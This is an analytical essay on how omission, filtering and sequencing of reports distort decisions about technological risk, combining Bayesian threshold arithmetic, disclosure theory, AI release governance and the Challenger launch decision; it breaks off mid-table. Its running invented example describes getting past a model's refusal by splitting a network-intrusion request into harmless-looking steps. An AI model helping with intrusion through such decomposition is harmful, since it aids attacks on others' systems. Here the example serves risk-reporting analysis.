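# How Selective Information Flow to Decision-Makers Distorts Choices about Technological Risk

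## How decisions about technological risk depend on what is reported

Selective information flow occurs when a decision-maker receives an unrepresentative part of what the organisation knows. It can happen in any large organisation, but it matters most where one person or a small group approves something that could do serious harm, such as a space launch, the use of a weapon or the release of an AI model, while other people hold the evidence about the danger. Sociologists have traced it in industrial accidents, and historians in intelligence failures. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, adds a way to work out whether a missing fact would have changed the decision.

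### Why decision-makers work from reports

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the person who decides whether to release a model can be several steps removed from the test results. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that might enable severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. If the model needs special protections, a Safeguards Report describes them and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees these decisions and can demand further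 reports, and the board can reverse them.

At least two sets of people handle the test results before the chief executive sees anything, and a director is one step further removed. The rules don't stop either of them from asking for the raw test logs, but few people in those jobs would have the time to read them or the training to judge them. The details of the procedure may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. The same advisory group and board committee still appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, where the company writes that they "may" review and oversee its safety determinations.

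Anthropic, a rival developer, also gives its directors a document written by staff, the Risk Report, to which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) devotes a chapter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose board members, must approve the report when the case for proceeding depends partly on how little risk the model adds to what already exists. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also required regular briefings for the Trust. In each instance the overseers judge an account that employees prepared.

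Reports to heads of government have even less room for detail. Items in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the US president receives, typically run to one page, according to The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief*. The introduction to the CIA's *Intelligence Community Policymaker Integration* acknowledges that many of the officials who read intelligence have little or no background in it. War on the Rocks' *More Art than Science* illustrates the difficulties that can result with the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, in which analysts tried to fit a highly technical assessment into a few sentences while keeping the sources and the levels of confidence.

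Most practical advice is for executives to ask for less information. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide with examples from US state transport departments, recommends asking staff for the top three things they want to convey before a decision, and requesting detail only on the points that weigh most. According to Amstat News' *Get to the Decision*, Pentagon executives move from topic to topic all day, and an analyst who cannot present findings in a form executives can absorb quickly ends up with the unimportant tasks. People who brief senior officials therefore have a career reason to leave information out.

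Three points out of fifty can represent the fifty fairly if whoever picks them picks the ones that bear most on the decision. They can mislead if something else governs the choice, such as how unwelcome a point is. The same National Academies guide warns that unpleasant information tends to drop out on its way up an organisation. This warning is based on practitioners' experience, not measurement, but it applies to a request for three points because the person choosing them may have reasons to leave out an unwelcome one. Psychological research on how people draw meaning from complex material, which *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* applies to intelligence analysis, supports giving readers the bottom line and the precise details side by side.

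### Omission, filtering and sequencing

Suppose an AI company has finished a model and its chief executive must decide on Friday whether to release it. On Monday, a tester discovers that the model, which is supposed to refuse to help anyone break into computer networks, can be made to help by splitting the request into small, harmless-looking steps. This works in 6 of 20 attempts, and the tester does not know why.

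*Omission* means that someone in the organisation knows a relevant fact and nobody reports it to the person who decides. It requires no false statement. The tester leaves his discovery out of the report because it falls outside the planned list of tests, and the chief executive reads that the model passed every planned test, which is true. Similarly, in the debate before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the comparison of launch temperature with damage to the booster joints left out the earlier flights that had come back with no such damage.

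*Filtering* happens when people shorten, soften or reclassify a report as they pass it on. For example, a tester reports that a safeguard failed in 6 of 20 attempts for unknown reasons. His team leader passes this on as "some failures under unusual prompting, investigation under way". The head of safety, who has only one slide, writes "minor robustness issues, being addressed". Both would probably defend their wording as a fair summary.

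*Sequencing* is the order and timing in which facts and options reach a decision-maker. The chief executive might receive the tester's full finding, including the numbers, but only late on Thursday, after three days of briefings on expected sales and after she has promised the model to customers. If she had received it on Monday, she might have stopped the release. Facts always arrive in some order, but the order distorts a decision when the same facts in a different order would have led to a different choice.

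These categories can overlap. If the head of safety drops the line from her slide, filtering has produced an omission, and the fault is hers, not the tester's, because he reported what he found.

Omitting or filtering information is different from lying, from not knowing a fact, and from overruling a warning. The head of safety would have lied if she had written that the safeguard held in all 20 attempts, because she knew that was false. Omission and filtering are harder to police than lying because every sentence may be accurate and the people involved may not intend to mislead anyone. If no tester had ever tried splitting a request, the failure would have been in the testing, and better reporting could not have fixed it. If the chief executive reads "6 of 20", understands it, and releases the model anyway, her decision could be terrible, but not because the information failed to reach her.

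A case is harder to classify when the relevant knowledge is split between people. One employee knows that the trick works, and another knows that a customer plans to give the model access to sensitive networks, but neither knows what the other knows. Nobody has noticed the danger, even though the two facts together reveal it. It seems right to treat this as a failure of information flow, because the problem would have come to light if either employee had told the other what they knew.

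### The decision threshold

No executive can wait until a system is certainly safe. She has to judge whether the chance of serious harm is low enough, and the *decision threshold* is the probability of serious harm above which she would refuse to go ahead. It depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that releasing a sound model gains 1 unit, that releasing a flawed one loses 49, and that holding the model back gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability of a flaw, the average result of releasing is

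(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 49 = 1 − 50*p*

This is above zero only when *p*, the chance of a flaw, is below 2%, so release is the better choice only below that threshold. In general, the threshold equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A loss of 9 would put it at 10%, and a loss of 999 at 0.1%. If holding the model back also loses half a unit, the threshold rises from 2% to 3%.

A report affects the decision when it moves the estimate across the threshold. This is separate from how far the estimate moves, as an example with invented figures and the 2% threshold shows.

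| Chance of a flaw before the report | Chance after it | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | Release | Release |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | Release | Hold back |
| 5% | 30% | Hold back | Hold back |

The report in the last row contains by far the worst news, and losing it would have changed nothing about the release. (It might still matter for other decisions, such as how much to spend on repairs.)

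AI companies do not usually put a number on their decision threshold, the probability of serious harm above which they would refuse to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes weighing the scale and probability of harm and leaving safety margins, but gives no such number. The thresholds it defines are *capability* thresholds, which describe what a model can do and are easy to confuse with a decision threshold. OpenAI had thought that its model Astra might reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical, and *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reported that after further tests the company believed it did. Astra had therefore crossed a capability threshold and required stronger safeguards. Whether to release it then depended on how likely serious harm remained with those safeguards in place. Such a decision can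 be to wait, as when OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### How evidence should change a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence in a report should change an estimate, and therefore whether the report would move the estimate past the threshold. Evidence should raise the probability of a flaw to the extent that it is more common when there is a flaw than when there is none. A test result that is equally common among flawed and sound models should not change the estimate, however alarming it looks.

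Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models similar to the one awaiting release have a serious flaw, so the chance of a flaw before testing is 1%. Testers find a way around the safeguard in 6 of the 10 flawed models. They also find one in 99 of the 990 sound models, where it works in the laboratory but gives an attacker nothing useful. Of the 105 models with such a finding, 6 are flawed, so a finding raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 5.7%.

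The finding raises the probability that the model is flawed only to 5.7%, even though it turns up in 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, because sound models are far more numerous. But 5.7% is still nearly three times the threshold, so an executive who hears of the finding should hold the model back. An executive who does not hear of it will still put the probability at 1% and release the model.

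The sum is quicker with odds. The starting estimate is 1 flawed model to 99 sound ones. The finding is six times as common among flawed models (60% against 10%), so the first number is multiplied by six. The odds become 6 to 99, which is again a probability of 5.7%. Evidence only has to be a little more than twice as common among flawed models as among sound ones to raise the estimate from 1% to the 2% line.

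Softer wording weakens the evidence, as the same calculation shows. Suppose that managers write "minor robustness issues, being addressed" about 90% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones, because most projects have some loose end. The phrase is then only one and a half times as common among flawed models as among sound ones. After reading it, the chief executive correctly puts the odds of a flaw at 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%, and releases the model.

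By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the product is the same in any order. The same facts should therefore lead to the same estimate, which is why sequencing counts as a distortion. A delay in reporting can still legitimately affect the decision if stopping has become more expensive in the meantime. Each piece of evidence must also add something new, so two memos about the same 20 attempts count only once.

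The value of the tester's reports also follows from the 1,000 models. An executive who never hears of the findings releases all of the models, gaining 990 and losing 10 × 49 = 490, a net gain of 500. An executive who does hear of them holds back the 105 models with a finding and releases the other 895, of which 4 are flawed. She gains 891 and loses 4 × 49 = 196, a net gain of 695. The reports are therefore worth 195 units over the 1,000 decisions, even though they lead her to hold back 99 sound models.

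Nobody has a thousand comparable models, and in a real case most of these inputs are judgements. The arithmetic still helps show what someone would have to believe for a decision to be reasonable, and how wrong the figures would have to be to change the answer.

### Four questions for any case

After a disaster it is tempting to blame the reporting, because somebody, somewhere, usually had a worry. Four questions help to test that explanation.

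1. What did people in the organisation know at the time?
2. Who knew it?
3. What did the decision-maker hear, and when?
4. Would the missing item have changed the decision?

The first question covers only what was known at the time, and answering it without hindsight takes some discipline. The answer to the second shows where the information stopped being passed on. If only the tester knew, the problem began with him or with the list of planned tests. If the head of safety also knew, the problem was higher up in the organization.

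Slides, minutes and emails are far better evidence than memories for answering the third question, because an executive under investigation has a reason to recall hearing nothing and her subordinates have a reason to recall warning her. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning, but makes no similar promise about what the chief executive reads or hears. Answering the third question also identifies the cases in which the decision-maker received the warning and overrode it.

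The fourth is usually the hardest, because the answer depends on one person's estimate and threshold on a particular day. In the invented case, a chief executive who faces a loss of 49 would have held the model back if she had seen the tester's numbers. If the potential loss were 9, her threshold would be 10%, and she would have released the model even after seeing the 5.7% figure. The slide would have been just as misleading, but it would not have caused the release. Investigators rarely have figures like these, but they can look at how the same person responded to similar news on other occasions and how close the decision was without the missing item.

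## Omission: what a decision-maker can infer from what is missing

Anyone who reads that a model passed five safety tests should also want to know how many tests the testers ran. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw before testing, and that a flawed model fails each test 50% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, independently of its other results. The testers run eight tests, the model fails three, and the report lists only the five passes.

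An executive who sees five passes and assumes that only five tests were run will lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.6%, because a flawed model passes five in a row about 3% of the time and a sound one about 59% of the time. If she had seen all eight results, she would have put the chance at 42%, because five passes and three failures are more than six times as common among flawed models as among sound ones.

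Now suppose she knows that her staff show her only passes, and thinks it equally likely that they ran five tests or eight. On average across the two cases, a flawed model would produce this report 12.5% of the time and a sound one about 31%. She therefore puts the probability that the model is flawed at 4.3%.

| What the executive believes or sees | Chance of a flaw | Decision at the 2% threshold |
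|---|---|---|
| Five tests, five passes | 0.6% | Release |
| Five passes, from either five or eight tests | 4.3% | Hold back |
| Eight tests, five passes and three failures | 42% | Hold back |

To make the right decision, she only has to think there is more than about a 27% chance that the staff ran eight tests, since her estimate then passes 2%. If someone tells her they ran eight, she can infer that three failed, because the staff show every pass and showed her only five. This is one reason for rules that require staff to report every test.

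### Why silence should give itself away

In theory, leaving out bad results should not mislead a decision-maker. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a seller who knows a product's quality will end up revealing it, even when it is poor, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

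The reasoning is easiest to follow in a laboratory game from *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or sends nothing. The sender cannot lie. The receiver guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

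If every sender kept quiet, the receiver's best guess would be 3, the average. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 would show it too. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 would also show it. Only a sender with a 1 gains nothing by showing it, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

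Each step of this argument needs the same four premises.

1. The sender has the information, and the receiver knows that.
2. The sender can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie about it.
3. The sender always wants a higher guess, and the receiver knows that too.
4. The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence, and the sender expects this.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined what happens without the first premise. Suppose that half the time the sender never learns the number and has no way to prove this. Silence may then mean only that the sender doesn't know the number. If senders who know the number hide a 1 or a 2, the average number behind a silence is about 2.6, so those senders gain by hiding and a sender with a 3 still gains by showing it. The low numbers stay hidden even from a perfectly rational receiver who knows how senders behave.

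Executives are often in the position Dye describes, because they do not know which tests their staff ran or what anyone noticed. They can also put themselves in it by asking for only the three most important points, as advice on briefing often recommends. That request gives everyone an innocent reason for not mentioning a fourth.

The fourth premise fails because people are too trusting. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so silence had no innocent explanation. Senders still showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about withheld numbers, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

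The feedback is what worries me least about a laboratory and most about a boardroom.

Players in a laboratory experiment can learn within an hour what kind of information others tend to withhold, but an executive who approves a few releases a year may never find out what her staff left off a slide, especially if nothing goes wrong. A VoxEU column about this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

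### Choosing which tests to run

Staff can also shape the evidence by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must truthfully report the result of any investigation to a judge who knows how the investigation works. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge correctly concludes that each incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60.

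The same trick works on the executive with the 2% threshold. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a flaw. A team that wants releases designs a test that every sound model passes, along with 18 of the flawed ones. A model that passes then has an 18 in 918 chance of being flawed, just under 2%, so she releases all 918. She gains 1 for each sound model and loses 49 for each flawed one, which nets her 900 − 882 = 18. A test that caught every flaw would have netted her 900. The team hid no results from her, so asking for all of them would not help, and she would have to ask why the team chose this test.

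Real teams can rarely tune a test this finely, and most aren't trying to. But a team that runs only the tests it has time for can end up with a set that most flawed models would pass.

### The flights missing from the Challenger debate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket.

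Crews assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site. The segments met at *field joints*, each with two rubber O-rings to keep the hot gas inside. Rising pressure at ignition flexed the metal and widened the gap, and the rings had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

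The shuttle had flown 24 times before, and engineers had been able to inspect the boosters from 23 of those flights. On seven, heat had damaged O-rings in the field joints. The joint temperatures on those seven flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The worst damage was at the cold end, but there was plenty at the warm end too. According to the Commission, the managers who considered temperature on the night before the launch looked only at flights with damage. Including the flights without damage reveals a link between low temperature and O-ring damage.

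| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

(The Commission counted 20 warm flights, which includes one whose boosters sank.)

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. The pattern also holds among flights after early 1984, when crews began testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and made damage more common. All four cold flights came after that change and had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm flights that came after it.

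In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) reanalysed the data. Their introduction explains that people left the flights with no damage off the graph because they thought these flights held no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry reprints that introduction for statistics students in *Challenger* and points out that the misleading pattern owed much to one warm flight, at 75°F, on which two O-rings were damaged. He asks whether people would have read the same incomplete graph correctly if only one O-ring had been damaged on that flight.

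Disclosure theory explains this mistake poorly because it describes senders who hide bad news from receivers who ought to suspect them. Here the missing data came from the 16 flights without O-ring problems. A suspicious executive who asked to see every O-ring problem would have received data on only the seven flights that misled everyone.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. At 5:45 pm they raised their concern with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought the engineers were recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood urged Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed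 the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz did not, and he confirmed to the Commission that the decision was his.

A second call began at 8:45 pm. Boisjoly described the coldest flight so far, at 53°F, on which hot gas had blown past the first O-ring and left a broad arc of jet-black grease. Someone replied that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he lacked the data and had been trying to get more since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

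George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer, muted the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to put on his "management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers.

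Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that on this evening he had found himself trying to prove that it would fail, which he could not do. Requiring such proof sets the probability of failure needed to stop a launch close to 100%, and no honest reading of the evidence could have supported a figure that high. Physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that most of the joints did not fail even on the day of the launch.

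When the line reopened at about 11 pm, Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The managers at Marshall had not heard the argument in Utah, and Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him. But Mulloy and Reinartz had some reason to doubt that the silence meant agreement, because Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had spent the break arguing with them for a delay.

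About half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, which heavy seas were driving back towards shore. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that this was because the question belonged at his level and had been resolved there, and because the launch broke no written rule about the temperature of the joints.

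At 5 am the two men told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was outside the chain of approval and passed nothing on. Jesse Moore, the NASA headquarters official at the top of the launch chain, testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections. So did Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center.

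### Would the missing facts have stopped the launch?

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known everything. Thomas said he would have waited for 53°F, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers were opposed. Both were speaking after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been hard to give. Lucas also admitted he knew before the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against it.

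Hardy's remark is better evidence, because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. Marshall would probably not have launched if Thiokol had stood by its first recommendation. But Thiokol had reversed that recommendation by the time of the late call to Aldrich. A short, accurate summary would have told Aldrich that the contractor had been worried and was now satisfied. He would probably have changed his mind only if Mulloy or Reinartz had added that McDonald was still objecting, and neither of them knew the full extent of the opposition in Utah.

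Headquarters had also heard about the O-rings in August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every known case of erosion. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. But the managers concluded in the same briefing that it was safe to keep flying, and NASA flew five more missions before Challenger. Headquarters heard much less about the link with cold. After the 53°F flight in January 1985, an 18-page analysis at Marshall included a warning that low temperature made leaks past the rings more likely, but the one-page chart that headquarters received did not mention temperature.

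Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated what a fuller analysis would have shown. They fitted a logistic regression, which here estimates how the probability of failure varies with temperature, to data from the 23 earlier flights. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure to be at least 13% at the launch temperature of 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Anyone willing to accept a 2% risk but not a 13% risk should have waited until it was 60°F. The 13% figure is rough because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

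NASA did not usually ask for such numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". In his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

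This gap affects how much a warning can change a decision. A warning that is ten times as common before a disaster as before a safe flight raises an engineer's estimate from 1% to about 9%, so an engineer with a threshold of 2% would now refuse to launch. The same warning raises the manager's estimate to only 1 in 10,000. To reach 2%, the manager would need evidence about 2,000 times as common before disasters, and Boisjoly's photographs were far weaker than that. If Aldrich and Moore shared the managers' estimate, telling them about the soot might have achieved little, and the fact most likely to persuade them was that the people who built the boosters did not want to launch.

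### Bad charts or missing data?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to show the evidence for it. None of the charts they faxed to NASA plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew a graph that did, using a single index for the severity of the damage, and it makes the danger of launching at around freezing look obvious.

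Boisjoly joined Robison and others in a reply, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that Tufte's graph mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, and used temperatures the engineers did not have that night. They also said it measured the wrong kind of damage. The engineers were mainly afraid of *blow-by*, in which gas escapes past a ring before it seals. Tufte's index combined this with *erosion*, in which gas eats into the rubber, and which can happen to a ring that has already sealed.

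The Commission's published flight records support them on this last point. Only two of the 23 flights had blow-by in a field joint, the coldest at 53°F and another at 75°F. A graph of blow-by alone for all the flights would have had one point at the cold end, another among the warm flights and zeros everywhere else, and it would have persuaded nobody. The engineers' case depended on how much blacker and wider the soot was on the cold flight, and on bench tests of how well the rubber sprang back. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not recovered after ten minutes. Even these results were hard to argue from, because shuttles had flown safely at 75°F.

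Tufte is right that the complete record contained a strong warning, but it appears only when blow-by, erosion and other heat damage are counted together. The engineers had a physical reason for keeping them apart, so it seems unfair to blame them for failing to draw, in one afternoon, a graph that conflicted with their understanding of the problem. The criticism fits the preceding year better, because after the flight at 53°F both organisations had time to gather the temperatures and look at every flight, and the Commission found that neither did.

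### How damage became normal

Sociologist Diane Vaughan explained that year differently. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly meet an unexpected result, find a technical reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal. On her account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk lives. She also stressed structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from people without anyone meaning to hide it.

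The history of the O-rings fits her description closely. The designers expected no erosion at all. Erosion appeared on the second flight, but the review for the third did not discuss it. In 1984, after more damage, analysts calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Reviewers called the risk acceptable because of this margin of about 5%. Then in April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six. Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette because each flight that survived made the next one feel safer.

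Normalisation also causes omissions that are hard to catch. Aldrich told the Commission that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the system that would have reported it to his office. Staff who sincerely consider something normal will leave it out even when their superior asks them to report everything unusual.

Some of the record is harder to fit with Vaughan's account, because at least two Thiokol engineers plainly did not regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a joint failure could cost lives. In October Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.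 Vaughan argues that the engineers lost on the final night because everyone in the room normally accepted that an argument needed numbers, and theirs rested on observation. I think this is consistent with the Commission's complaint that Marshall kept problems to itself.

Shared standards can explain why Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, but Mulloy and Reinartz could still choose whether to mention the argument to Aldrich.

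### When a true fact misleads

The case for reporting everything assumes that people will weigh what they hear properly. *Full Disclosure (2011)*, an essay by a risk communication consultant, takes seriously the worry that they may not. Some true and frightening facts give little information about the real danger, such as the rare cases in which a live polio vaccine causes polio. Someone who hears about these cases may reject a vaccine that would do far more good than harm. Judges keep gruesome photographs from a jury for the same reason, when the photographs would influence it more than they should.

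Suppose, in the earlier examples, that a finding should raise the executive's estimate only from 1% to 1.5%. She should still release the model, for an average gain of about 0.25 units. If the finding is so vivid that she panics and holds the model back, she loses that gain, and she would have decided better if the tester had kept quiet.

But the tester has to be right about which findings are harmless. Suppressing a finding that should raise the estimate to 5.7%, like the tester's earlier one, leads to a release that loses about 1.9 units on average. A tester who sometimes confuses the two kinds of finding would have to be right nearly nine times in ten for silence to improve results on average. He would also need to know the executive's threshold and what else she had heard, and his wish to see the model released could easily bias his judgement.

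It is usually better to report the finding along with how often it turns up in sound models. *Full Disclosure* also favours candour, partly because interested and educated audiences respond better to arguments that include the other side, and partly because people feel betrayed when they later learn that something was kept from them. The essay acknowledges that there is little research on the question, and it is about persuading the public, who can refuse a vaccine but do not employ the people advising them. The comparison with courts is weaker still, because when a manager drops a line from a slide, usually nobody else knows. A judge who excludes a photograph has looked at it and heard both sides argue about it, and a higher court can review the ruling.

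A true, reassuring fact misled people on the Challenger call. Gas had got past a ring at 75°F, and this persuaded managers that temperature was not the problem. The engineers might have won the argument if no one had mentioned that flight. They would also have had a better case if the managers had considered the flight alongside Boisjoly's photographs, which showed less soot and a paler colour than at 53°F, and the 16 warm flights whose field joints came back clean.

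## Filtering: how a report changes as it is summarised and passed upward

When Thiokol's managers rejoined the call the night before Challenger flew, they gave NASA a recommendation, but the people at Marshall did not hear the argument that had led to it. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) called this *uncertainty absorption*. Someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the person who did it.

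Suppose one tester attacks a safeguard 20 times and gets past it once, while another attacks it 2,000 times and gets past it 100 times. Both report that it fails about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25% for the first tester, and from about 4% to 6% for the second. An executive who reads only "5%" cannot tell which of these ranges applies.

Large organisations could not work without some summarising, but it gives a lot of power to the person who turns the evidence into a conclusion. If the head of safety writes only "safeguard adequate", the executive can accept or distrust that conclusion, but she lacks the evidence to form her own.

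### What survives six levels

Gordon Tullock, an economist and former diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that superiors cannot take in everything their subordinates know, so people at each level have to choose what to pass on. Their choices are biased, partly by hopes of promotion. According to an Econlib article on Tullock's work, supervisors in organisations without profits and losses to guide them promote people partly for flattery and popularity.

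Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, put the loss into numbers. If people at each of six levels pass on half of what they receive, the share that reaches the top is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

About 16 of 1,000 observations reach the top. An Econlib post on Downs calls this loss "information leakage", to match Downs's own term "authority leakage" for what orders lose on the way down.

The arithmetic gives every detail equal weight, but a good summary keeps the details that matter to the decision. The probability that a single vital finding gets through is a more useful measure.

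| Chance that each level passes on the vital finding | Chance that it gets through six levels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

If a vital finding must pass through six careful people in turn, and each recognises its importance nine times in ten, it will reach the decision-maker about 53% of the time. A second, separate route of the same kind would raise that to 78%. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If one manager drops a finding because everyone in the company considers such things normal, the next manager would probably have dropped it too.

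Counting layers can also overstate how much information an organisation loses. The top ranks of the US department responsible for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had grown from 10 layers to 18 by 1998, according to a Brookings article. If each layer halved the information, about four parts in a million would remain after 18 layers. Yet half of Washington, in the article's phrase, had heard about the laboratory's security weaknesses, and the difficulty was finding anyone who would take responsibility for them.

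### Shortening, softening and reclassifying

The three kinds of filtering do different kinds of damage.

*Shortening* removes detail without changing what remains. A tester writes that a safeguard failed in 6 of 20 attempts, and that all 6 failures came in conversations longer than an hour. His manager passes on only "6 of 20". The executive still has the right figure for her decision, but the engineers who have to repair the safeguard don't learn about the long conversations, which were their best clue. The National Academies' *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* notes that a full account of a risk may make sense only to experts, while a simpler one is selective, and critics can fairly attack it as inaccurate or manipulative.

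*Softening* keeps the subject but weakens the claim. For example, the tester's 6 failures in 20 became "minor robustness issues" on the head of safety's slide. If the executive knows how her staff write, she can correct for softening, but only on average, because the same mild phrase may describe a trivial problem in one report and a serious one in the next.

*Reclassifying* moves a matter into a different category, as when a doubt about safety becomes an item on the repair schedule or an incident is logged as "low impact". This can do the most harm, because in many organisations the category determines who sees an item and what they must do about it. NASA's problem database, for example, included foam strikes on the space shuttle only if someone had declared them "in-flight anomalies". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this hid the full trend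 from anyone who searched the database.

### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

Words for probability are easy to soften by accident, because writer and reader can understand the same word differently. In a March 1951 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had read it as far less likely.

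Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere in between. So the board had disagreed about the phrase's meaning before it ever reached the State Department, and the vague wording had kept the members from noticing. Kent wondered whether they had spent five months approving judgements on which they did not really agree.

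He and a colleague drew up a scale to fix the meanings.

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
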